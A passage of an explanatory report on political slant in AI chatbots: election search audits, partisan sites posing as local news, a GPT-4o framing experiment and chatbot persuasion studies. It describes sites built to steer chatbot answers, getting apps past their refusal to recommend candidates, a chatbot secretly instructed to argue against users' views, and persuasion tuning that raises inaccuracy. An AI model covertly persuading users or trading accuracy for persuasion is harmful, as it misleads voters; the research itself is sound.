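|---|---|---|
| Query | The model turns the question into one or more searches | The model, and the operator through the system prompt |
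| Search | An index of web pages returns a ranked list | The search engine, the operator (by allowing or excluding sites) and publishers (by admitting or blocking crawlers) |
| Reading | Software opens some of the pages and passes relevant passages to the model | The model, the operator's software, and publishers with paywalls |
| Answer | The model combines the passages with what it learned in training and cites some of the pages | The model, and the operator through the system prompt |

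The software typically finds relevant passages by comparing numerical representations of the meaning of texts, as *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) describes. It then ranks the passages, and the ranking may also depend on how recent a page is and how credible its source is.

In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for 18 days before the US midterms, and recorded more than 15,750 answers. The models differed in what they searched for. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini hardly searched for polls and concentrated on positions, while Grok searched for the candidates, the issues and how to vote. Voters who get an answer based on polls mostly learn who is ahead, so a model's choice of searches sets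 the agenda before it reads any pages.

The models also cited different sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either kind, and more than half of its citations were to news. GPT's most-cited news outlet was AP, Claude's was Yahoo, Gemini's was PBS and Grok's was the New York Times. When two models answered the same question on the same day, they usually shared less than 10% of their sources.

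Answers that cite different sources don't necessarily differ politically, since AP and PBS may report the same facts in much the same way. There is no sign that any developer planned these differences. But candidates' websites are written to win votes, so GPT's tendency to cite them means that campaigns can influence how part of an answer is framed.

### Truth Search AI

In August 2025, Trump Media & Technology Group, which runs Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, opened a public test of a search tool called Truth Search AI. The technology comes from Perplexity, whose own search tool answers questions and cites web pages as sources. Perplexity sells other businesses access to this technology through an API and lets them choose which sources it uses.

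Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* compared how Truth Search AI and Perplexity's free public tool answered the same seven questions at about the same time. Fox News was either the most common source or the only one in all seven of Truth Search AI's answers. Its other sources were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times, all conservative outlets. The public tool drew on a wider range of sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit, YouTube, NPR and Politico, and had none in common with Truth Search AI.

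One of the questions was whether the new "Naked Gun" film was any good. Fox News is not an obvious source of film reviews, so the pattern looks more like the result of a short list of permitted sites than of a search ranked by relevance. Perplexity told Axios that Truth Social would have set any such limit. Trump Media did not reply to Axios, which it was suing for defamation at the time, and its announcement of the tool mentioned no restrictions. The evidence therefore suggests that Trump Media narrowed the sources without telling users, but the company has not confirmed this.

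The answers differed less than the sources did. Axios also asked why Congress had impeached Trump, which crimes he had been convicted of and whether he had lost the 2020 election. In most cases, the two tools gave generally similar answers. Questions like these have factual answers, and even a newspaper friendly to a politician will usually report his convictions.

Questions of opinion leave more room for the choice of sources to affect the answer. Triedman and Shmatikov tested nine models on 107 contentious American issues from a debate website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. They asked each question in neutral wording and forced the model to pick a side, first with no other material and then with human-written arguments that were evenly balanced, three to one in favour of one side, or all on one side. Every model changed its stance on many issues depending on the arguments it received,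 and Grok 3 did so most.

However, the models did not always adopt the views they read. Without any arguments, they gave the same answer at least 95% of the time in 38.6% of model-issue pairs. Some of these stances did not change even when all the arguments opposed them, and a small Llama model became more favourable to a TikTok ban after reading arguments against one. Reading any arguments, even balanced ones, also made the Claude models refuse far less often. With nothing to read, Claude Opus 4 declined 83.3% of questions about gun control.

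*MILLSTONE* gives the model arguments directly instead of having it search, so it shows how a list of permitted sources could affect answers, not what Truth Social's list did. Answers can also be slanted without such a list. In the audit by the Center for Information Technology Policy, ChatGPT's answers leaned toward the user's party in what they emphasized, although their sources did not change substantially.

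### Why chatbots recommended Japan's Communist Party

Publishers can restrict a chatbot's sources even if nobody else does. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, argue that this happened in Japan's February 2026 election. The prime minister called the election at such short notice that the parties published their manifestos only days before the vote, and Japanese media reported that voters were turning to chatbots for guidance.

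The researchers invented voters and asked five models, in Japanese, which of eleven parties each voter should support on the party-list ballot. Each voter was male or female, lived in a city or in the country, and either gave no political opinion or held a left-leaning or right-leaning position on one of twelve issues. There were 2 × 2 × 25 = 100 voters in each of Japan's 11 electoral regions, or 1,100 per model per day. Four models answered on all seven days of the final week and the fifth, GPT-4o Mini, on five of them, for a total of 36,300 observations. In the prompt, the researchers told every model to search the web.

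When the voter gave no opinion, three of the models recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party in 41% to 50% of cases and the other two mostly declined to choose, so the models showed no common lean to the left. A single left-leaning opinion could change these results greatly. The table shows how many percentage points it added to the probability that a model would recommend the Communist Party, compared with giving no opinion.

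| The voter's opinion | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pacifist constitution | +54 | +66 | +37 | +97 |
| Be cautious about an espionage law | +57 | +67 | +85 | +91 |
| Ban corporate donations | +34 | +85 | +88 | +98 |
| Remove the sales tax on food | +5 | −7 | +6 | −2 |
| Accept more foreign workers | +1 | −7 | +6 | −1 |

The last two rows show that the models did not send every left-leaning voter to the Communists. Ten of the eleven parties promised some cut in the sales tax, so supporting a cut did little to single out any of them. On the constitution and most of the other issues, though, the recommendations were concentrated on one party for no obvious reason. The Communists hold about 0.9% of the seats in the lower house, and on every issue where they take a left-leaning position, at least one other party takes the same one.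 The voter's sex and place of residence made little difference.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to what the models could read. The Communist Party publishes a newspaper, *Akahata* ("Red Flag"), on a website that is free and open to crawlers, and its articles look like those of a commercial newspaper. Many of Japan's major newspapers disallow AI crawlers. The party's website was the second most cited for both GPT-5 Mini and the version of Grok that searched only the web. In a separate test, the researchers gave the models 30 web addresses to sort into news media and public relations. The models recognised newspapers and broadcasters almost every time, but they often classed the Communist Party's site as journalism, according to Hall's Free Systems essay *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*. Miyazaki and Hall concede that this is not clearly a mistake, because a party paper can also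 be a newspaper.

Their own data fit this explanation only in part. National newspapers were the main source in 48% of the answers from the web-only version of Grok, far ahead of party websites. The newspaper it cited most was Nikkei, which has sued to stop an AI company from using its work. Yet Grok recommended the Communists more readily than the models that cited fewer newspapers. A citation does not prove that a model read the whole article, so Grok may have seen little more than Nikkei's headlines. But a shortage of newspapers can hardly be the main reason for Grok's answers.

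The results without web search are harder to reconcile with the explanation. In March 2026, Miyazaki and Hall repeated the experiment on newer models, with 100 invented voters per model. A left-leaning opinion raised the probability that GPT-5.4 would recommend the Communists by 56 percentage points with search and 60 without. The figures were 46 and 40 for Grok 4.20, and 43 and 42 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from the main experiment, removing search substantially weakened the effect in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not in GPT-4o Mini or Grok 4.1 Fast.

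Most of these models, then, already associated left-leaning opinions with the Communist Party before they opened a web page. The paper's appendix calls the link "a structural feature of these models", while its abstract attributes it to the open website. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary from the university's Asia-Pacific research centre, goes further and says that access to sources drives the results. Both accounts could be true if *Akahata*'s open archive was also in the models' training data, but nobody has tested that. The Communist Party may also be the best-known party on the Japanese left, and the models may choose it for that reason.

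In the experiment's one deliberate change of sources, a second version of Grok searched X as well as the web. This raised the share of its recommendations going to Reiwa, a small radical-left party, by 1.9 percentage points, and lowered the Communists' share by 1.0 point and the Liberal Democrats' by 1.4. Adding Musk's network therefore did not move the answers to the right in Japan.

### Grok and GPT choose candidates in the US midterms

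The most lopsided results come from Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh. For its *AI Ballot 2026*, Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 contests. The prompt added, "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." The project covered races for the House, the Senate and governor, according to Blanco's *GPT elige demócratas, Grok elige republicanos* (2026). TechCrunch published the results in October 2026. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

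Both models had web access, and they used it differently:

| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Topics it searched for more | Immigration, taxes, crime, energy | Healthcare, abortion |
| Candidates it searched for | Usually both | More often the Democrat, sometimes only the Democrat |
| Prominent sources | X (41% of answers), a Christian conservative voter guide (39%), the conservative group Turning Point Action (23%), nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia | Wikipedia, AP, Axios, Reddit |

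A search for one candidate's views on abortion will return different pages from a search for both candidates' views on crime, so the query can bias the evidence even if the search engine is fair. The wording of the user's question matters too. When Miyazaki and Thompson asked Grok a more open question about the Senate races that same autumn, it used the New York Times more than any other outlet.

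At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated the test on 30 races with search turned off. GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined to choose in five races. Grok refused to choose in 27 races and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was "in the weights", meaning the numbers the model learned in training, while Grok's came from its searches.

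The evidence is fairly good for GPT, though 30 races is a small sample. It is weaker for Grok, because a refusal to answer doesn't show whether the model leans either way. Grok also wrote the one-sided searches itself, so something must have led it to them. Parikh suspects that both models were looking for reasons to justify a lean they already had. Hidden instructions are another possible explanation. Every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens that the researchers had not written and could not read or remove. These may have been political guidance, of the kind xAI has given Grok before, or just directions for using the search tool.

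OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested a developer's interface with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, whereas ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. The objection is correct about ordinary use of the apps. Both companies' consumer apps refused Convovo's question, and the Princeton audit found almost no outright recommendations in ChatGPT. Parikh later got recommendations from the apps with simple prompts, and they largely matched the earlier ones, but most voters don't try to get around a refusal.

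A forced choice also measures the direction of a preference but not its strength. If a model finds one party's candidates slightly better on the issues it happens to look up, it may name that party nearly every time and get the same score as a model with a strong preference. The 97% is good evidence that GPT-6.1 Sol leans toward Democrats when it has to choose, but it doesn't measure how far the model's ordinary answers lean. Parikh argues that the lean could still matter in less direct conversations, such as when someone asks which issues are most important in an election.

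### Partisan sites that look like local news

Operators and models are not the only ones choosing. Political groups now publish sites that resemble local newspapers, and chatbots cite them. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, put election questions to seven chatbots in an audit that its analysts published in Politico Magazine in September 2026. The questions involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this type. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of them:

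- ChatGPT: 70.8%
- Copilot and Perplexity: 54.2% each
- Claude: 50%
- Gemini: 41.7%
- Meta AI: 37.5%
- Grok: 29.2%

Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so a single answer changes its rate by about four percentage points, and the order of the chatbots in the middle of the list means little. The rates are also likely to be higher than they would be for election questions in general, because these questions were about particular partisan sites.

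Only one of the 168 answers identified a site it cited as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text. Two of the publications have names that reveal little about who owns them. The Alaska Independent belongs to American Independent Media, and The Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans. The similarly named Juneau Independent, a local outlet with no connection to either, reported who owned them. A voter who sees "The Alaska Independent" under an answer would need that report to judge the source. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes NewsGuard's analysts, who describe the result as "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries".

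Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. This is weak evidence that the chatbots favored left-leaning sites, because the progressive networks published far more articles in the period. A search engine that didn't factor in political leaning would also have returned more of them.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this finding because it charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. No outsider has repeated the audit, but two news organisations that don't sell such a product found much the same thing in their own tests. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report, describes a network of sites of unknown origin that promoted candidates in close House races. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of NPR's test (Bot Mutiny,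 *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds*, 2026). One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, claimed to report on southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about a single Democratic candidate.

The other test concerned the Ballot Brief, a reference site that one man on the political right built with AI to influence what chatbots told people about the election. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes the Washington Post's finding that ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. In the first round of tests, Claude relied on established non-profit voter guides, but in the second it often linked to the Ballot Brief as well.

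In these cases, the people behind the websites intended to influence the answers, and nothing suggests that the AI companies wanted to help them. The companies can limit this influence, though. NPR found that Google's products avoided promoting the same sites that ChatGPT cited.

### Who lets chatbots in

A newspaper can ask AI companies' crawlers to stay out by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore the file, which is why Japan's newspaper publishers issued a statement in 2025 urging AI companies to obey it. Two of the largest papers, Asahi Shimbun and Nikkei, have also sued Perplexity in Tokyo for $14.9 million each. A paywall, by contrast, withholds the article from anyone who has not paid, although a search engine may still show the headline and a summary.

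These measures protect the newspapers' income, but they also change the mix of sources that remain. Suppose a search finds ten useful pages: six from newspapers, two from political parties and two from elsewhere. If five of the newspaper pages drop out, the parties' share rises from 20% to 40%, although no party has published anything new. The lost pages will usually be independent reporting, because newspapers need readers to pay, while parties and campaign groups are glad to give their articles away. Similarly, when publishers began to block the software that collects training data, the share of pages from government-controlled outlets in that data rose.

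An AI company can regain access to a source by buying a licence. OpenAI has deals with AP, Axios and Reddit, and all three were prominent among GPT's sources in Convovo's test. The deals may explain that, but AP's reports are also free to read on many other sites, so they would probably turn up anyway. If licences do affect which sources GPT uses, then a copyright contract also influences which accounts of an election people read. The newsletter Anchor Change says that companies make these decisions "without elections in mind". It considers OpenAI's agreement with Democracy Works, which provides voting information, an exception because OpenAI chose that source specifically for questions about elections.

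Paying to license good sources does not guarantee good answers. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* argues that licensing has mostly made inaccurate retrieval seem more legitimate. For instance, a chatbot may cite AP's report on a candidate, or find another site's rewrite that leaves out the disputed part.

Hall would like publishers and AI companies to negotiate access. He discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, which would benefit from such access. His other proposal, which would not require newspapers to open their archives, is for election authorities or nonpartisan groups to publish every party's positions in one standard format that software can read. Germany and the Netherlands already have popular websites that compare parties' positions, and the German one had more than 21 million users in 2021. With a source like that, a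 chatbot could at least have told a Japanese voter who wanted to keep the pacifist constitution that several parties agreed with them.

Structured lists of promises would not show whether a party keeps them. Hall expects parties to start writing for chatbots, as they once did for search engines. He found that GPT-5.4 mostly repeated what candidates for a Florida seat said about themselves, and he wants models to check such claims against voting records and independent assessments. That would make answers harder for a campaign to manipulate but give the developer more influence over which evidence counts.

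## Accurate facts, different frames: GPT-4o on two historical events

A slant in a chatbot's answers affects politics only if it affects the people who read them. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested for such an effect on readers. In the study, 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two events in US history and then gave their opinions on related issues. Some accounts came from Wikipedia and the rest from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. GPT-4o's accounts were all factually accurate, but readers' opinions still differed slightly depending on which version they read, even when nobody had told GPT-4o to take a side.

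### Two events, four versions

The first text was about the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups that began protesting in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1968. The students wanted universities to teach the histories and cultures of ethnic minorities, and their campaign led many universities to create departments of Ethnic Studies. The second was about the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when about 65,000 workers stopped work for five days.

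The researchers chose these events because few Americans know much about them. Daniel Karell, the senior author, said in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) that they would probably have found no effect with an event like the September 11 attacks, about which many people already have firm opinions. He had half expected to find no effect with the lesser-known events either.

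Each participant read one of four versions, chosen at random, and got the same version for both events. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, a companion paper on the same participants, describe how the team made the texts:

- **Wikipedia:** the encyclopedia's articles, lightly edited to match the length of GPT-4o's texts.
- **Default:** GPT-4o's summaries, with no political instructions.
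- **Liberal:** GPT-4o's summaries after a system message containing questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, with liberal answers.
- **Conservative:** the same, with conservative answers.

The default version tests latent bias, and the last two test prompted bias. The survey answers gave GPT-4o a general political outlook, and the model inferred what someone with that outlook would stress about a strike.

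After each text, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across both events.

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
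| Conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| Default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| Liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |

All three differences from Wikipedia are statistically significant but small. A difference of 0.10 is equivalent to one reader in ten moving a full step, say from "moderate" to "somewhat liberal", while the other nine don't move. Cohen's d divides the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a d of 0.14 means that a random reader of the default version would be more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the text made no difference. For the liberal version, the figure is about 58%.

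Shu and colleagues describe the default version's effect as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one. This makes the effect sound larger than it is, because 3.47 and 3.57 fall just on either side of the midpoint between those two answers.

### Two accurate accounts of one strike

The following two summaries show how accounts of the strike can differ even when both are accurate. They are illustrations and do not come from the experiment.

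| Sentence | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In January 1919, Seattle's shipyard workers went on strike for higher pay after wartime controls had held down their wages. | On 6 February 1919, a general strike brought much of Seattle to a standstill. |
| 2 | On 6 February, other unions joined them, and about 65,000 workers were now on strike. | About 65,000 workers stayed away from their jobs, many of whom had no dispute with their own employers. |
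| 3 | The strikers opened kitchens and kept essential hospital services running. | Streetcars stopped, and a strike committee decided which services could continue. |
| 4 | With soldiers in the city and the mayor threatening martial law, the unions called off the strike on 11 February. | Soldiers and extra police guarded the city, some unions went back to work, and the strike collapsed on 11 February without winning a pay rise. |

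The main difference in the first sentence is the order of events. Version A starts in January with a grievance, so the general strike looks like a response to low pay. Version B starts in February with the disruption and doesn't mention pay until the end. In the second sentence, the other unions either "joined" the shipyard workers, which suggests solidarity, or stopped work without any dispute of their own, which makes the strike look unjustified.

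Both third sentences describe, in part, how the strikers' committee let some services continue. In version A this looks responsible, while in version B the committee seems to have taken over the city. The fourth sentence suggests that the strike ended because of pressure from the authorities in A and because support faded in B. "Called off" also implies a decision, while "collapsed" implies a failure. Version A omits that the workers won no pay rise, and version B omits the kitchens.

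A reader of either version could correctly say when the general strike began, how many people took part and when it ended. But a reader of version A has more reason to think that strikes are an appropriate way to settle disputes.

Individual words may matter less than where an account starts. In *Can AI Debias the News* (2026), researchers had a language model replace the emotive words in partisan news with milder synonyms but keep the structure of the story. Conservative readers did not find the result less biased or more trustworthy. Going by that experiment, changing "collapsed" to "ended" would do little to make version B seem fairer to a union member. However, the experiment measured perceived bias, and milder words could still affect readers' opinions without their noticing.

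### How firm the result for the default version is

The researchers also looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately. The liberal version moved each group between 0.18 and 0.21 points to the left. The conservative version moved conservatives 0.17 points to the right but had no significant effect on liberals or moderates. The default version had no significant effect on any group, and a further statistical analysis provided moderate evidence that it had no effect at all.

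That is hard to reconcile with the overall result, because a text that had no effect in any group cannot have changed the average. The default version may have had a small effect in every group that the researchers could detect only by pooling all the readers. Or its readers may have happened to include a few more liberals than Wikipedia's readers did. Either way, the evidence that the latent bias influenced readers is weaker than the evidence that the liberal instruction did.

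Using Wikipedia as the baseline is another problem, as it was in the studies of Grokipedia. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o moved readers to the left or Wikipedia moved them to the right. Karell and colleagues chose Wikipedia because people use it, not because they consider it unbiased.

An experiment on search results did include people who read no summary. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms, and others had none. The summaries shifted readers' attitudes in the direction of their stance by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with people who saw no summary (d = 0.25 for benefits and −0.27 for harms). Summaries that stressed harms also changed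 what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either. This is good evidence that the framing of a short AI text can move opinion by itself, but the researchers chose the summaries' stance, so we can learn little from it about how slanted ordinary summaries are.

Both historical events were campaigns by the left, so a vivid account of either might increase sympathy for the left whoever wrote it. Shu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o summarise a wider range of events, including protests against unions and race riots against Black Americans. The default summaries still tended to have a liberal framing, even with a simpler system message. But the researchers did not test these summaries on readers, and a "liberal" account of a race riot may be one that most conservatives would accept too. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o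 with newer models, which may frame history differently.

Nothing in the study suggests that OpenAI wanted its model to frame strikes or student protests in this way. Yale University's announcement of the study, *AI's hidden bias* (2026), attributes the slant to the model's training. In it, Karell added that the companies that develop these models can shape people's opinions. The two prompted versions are the better evidence for that claim. The researchers put their political instructions in the system message, where an operator such as xAI puts its own, and the average opinions of the two groups of readers ended up 0.31 points apart.

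Framing may not shift opinions equally in both directions, since the conservative version mainly influenced people who were already conservative. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instruction may have conflicted with GPT-4o's latent bias, while the liberal one may have matched it. If so, a model with a different latent bias could show the opposite pattern.

### Better recall of the facts

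Participants also took a short quiz on each event. Karell and colleagues found that readers of the default version answered more questions correctly than readers of Wikipedia, with an effect size of 0.48, more than three times the effect on opinions. This may be because GPT-4o's texts tended to have shorter sentences and were easier to read. Telling people that an AI had written the text did not significantly change their scores.

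The slanted summaries also improved recall, and readers of the conservative one did slightly better than readers of the other two GPT-4o texts. A teacher who gave students the same quiz would conclude that the slanted summaries had worked well, and would not see from the scores that the students had also absorbed a political frame.

Better recall might also explain part of the default version's effect on opinions. People who learn more about why students protested may sympathise with them more, even if the text is no more slanted than Wikipedia's. But recall cannot explain the conservative version's effect, because its readers remembered at least as much and their opinions shifted in the opposite direction.

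Other research found that AI summaries can make people learn less. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants, in which people who learned about a topic from a chatbot's summary later offered fewer concrete facts than people who had used web search. The results probably differ from those of Karell and colleagues because that study gave everyone a finished text of similar length and tested them immediately, whereas people who search have to find and compare sources themselves. Someone who compares several sources is also more likely to see more than one frame.

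### Whether small effects add up

In Yale University's announcement, Karell calls the effects "modest" but says they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. He told Dolan that further research would have to determine this. His own experiment could not show whether the effects lasted even a day or grew with further reading, because participants read two texts and gave their opinions immediately afterwards.

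The effects of repeated sessions can't simply be added together. At 0.10 points per session, ten sessions would turn the average moderate into someone who is somewhat liberal, which is implausible. Effects often fade, a tenth summary may repeat what the reader already knows, and summaries of different subjects affect different opinions. But someone who gets most of their history from one chatbot may encounter the same slant each time, with little else to offset it.

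The closest test so far found that the effects of repeated persuasion accumulated little. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks later, those users' opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, about a quarter of the effect of GPT-4o's default summaries. The effect did not clearly grow across the weekly surveys. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

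The chatbot seldom had a chance to make its case about basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of these users never saw it do so. But seeing more of the arguments did not seem to have a larger effect. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most chances to raise the subject received more than twice as many arguments as those whose conversations offered the fewest, and their opinions changed no more.

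A side experiment came closer to testing framing. For one week, the researchers asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a favourable view to some and a balanced view to others. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later. A one-sided account can therefore influence opinions for weeks, at least when people have been asked to discuss the subject.

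Unlike the covert arguments, a latent slant does not depend on an opening in the conversation, because it is part of the answer whenever a user asks about the subject. It may also be harder to notice. Users who received the covert arguments rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other users did, and they were less willing to keep using it. The results suggest that occasional hints about one policy have little cumulative effect, but they do not show what years of consistently framed answers would do.

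Experiments on older media also show that sustained exposure can change opinions without changing political loyalties. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla described one such experiment to Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. In 2020 they paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for four weeks, typically seven hours a week. The two channels covered different facts, and the viewers' beliefs about events and about which issues mattered moved toward CNN's coverage. Their rating of Donald Trump fell by about three points, but the experiment had no detectable effect on how they voted.

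Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found something similar on X in 2023. Users who switched from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one for seven weeks became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policies and current events, but did not change their party allegiance. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following the conservative activists it had shown them. A one-off chatbot summary does not leave people following accounts that keep showing them similar content. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, one of the researchers called the effects small but noted that they appeared after only seven weeks, while people have used such feeds for years.

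Small effects can also add up across people. Velez and colleagues estimate that their covert arguments would have changed support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about one percentage point, though the true figure could be zero. They note that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. But few conversations give a chatbot the chance to influence political views. They cite Anthropic's analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, in which about 0.5% concerned elections or voting and about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues at all.

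## Experiments on explanations that change minds

GPT-4o's history summaries moved readers' opinions only slightly, but conversations can move opinions much further, even when they read like ordinary explanations. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether rent control works. The chatbot lists six accurate findings, all against it. The user replies that rent control is the only reason their sister can stay in her flat. The chatbot agrees that rent control helps people who already have a flat, and adds two findings about people still looking for one.

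The user gets relevant facts and a reply to a personal doubt, in an even tone, from a program that does not seem to gain anything from the answer. The exchange does not resemble a campaign leaflet, and the user would probably be more careful about the same points from a landlord with something to gain.

### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

In December 2025, Nature and Science each published a large study of persuasion by chatbots on the same day. The Nature paper, *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* by Hause Lin and colleagues, was about elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. The researchers instructed it to argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and to be positive, respectful and fact-based. Participants knew it would try to persuade them.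 They exchanged three rounds of messages with it and rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward Trump. These points measure how strongly people preferred a candidate, so they do not translate directly into votes. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect". It was still about four times the effect of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. About a third of it remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025).

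The team repeated the experiment with more than 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland before those countries' 2025 elections. The chatbots moved voters there by about ten points, Smithsonian Magazine reports. The effect also reached double digits in a smaller test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. One possible reason that opinions moved more on psychedelics than on Trump is that most Americans already had firm opinions about him, while few had thought much about psychedelics.

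Much of the chatbots' persuasive effect depended on facts. When the researchers stopped the chatbots from citing facts and data, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Emotional appeals and direct calls to vote were rarer and less persuasive. It is harder to tell how much the calm tone contributed, because the researchers told the chatbots to be respectful. Vargiu and Nai take the results as a hopeful sign that civility still matters, but testing this properly would require a comparison with a rude chatbot that cites the same facts.

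Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, links this to earlier findings that right-leaning Americans share misleading content more often, a pattern the models may have learned from their training data. If so, even if a developer offered both parties the same chatbot with the same instruction to be truthful, one party's voters would still hear more false claims.

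### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, examines which features of a chatbot matter most for persuasion. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. The effect is the difference in agreement between people who had such a conversation and people who did not.

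The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Telling the models simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while telling them to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, the most of any strategy. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than the simple instruction, as was "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out people's own experiences. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

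Conversations were also more persuasive than 200-word messages by the same models, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. This may be because the models could reply to people's own doubts, but a conversation of seven turns also has room for more facts than a short message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), however, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Tailoring arguments to the individual had no clear benefit in that study and added only 0.4 points in the Science study.

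Post-training mattered more than the size of the model. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small Llama model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, similar to GPT-4o's at the time. OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o raised its effect by a similar amount, from 8.6 points for the August 2024 version to 11.8 for the March 2025 version. Nothing in the study suggests that OpenAI was trying to make the model more persuasive, so a developer may change how persuasive its model is without meaning to.

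The more persuasive models and prompts also tended to be less accurate. The researchers estimated the effect of combining the best model, prompt and training. The last row of the table is the product of the two rows above it.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
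| Inaccurate claims per conversation | about 0.9 | about 6.6 |

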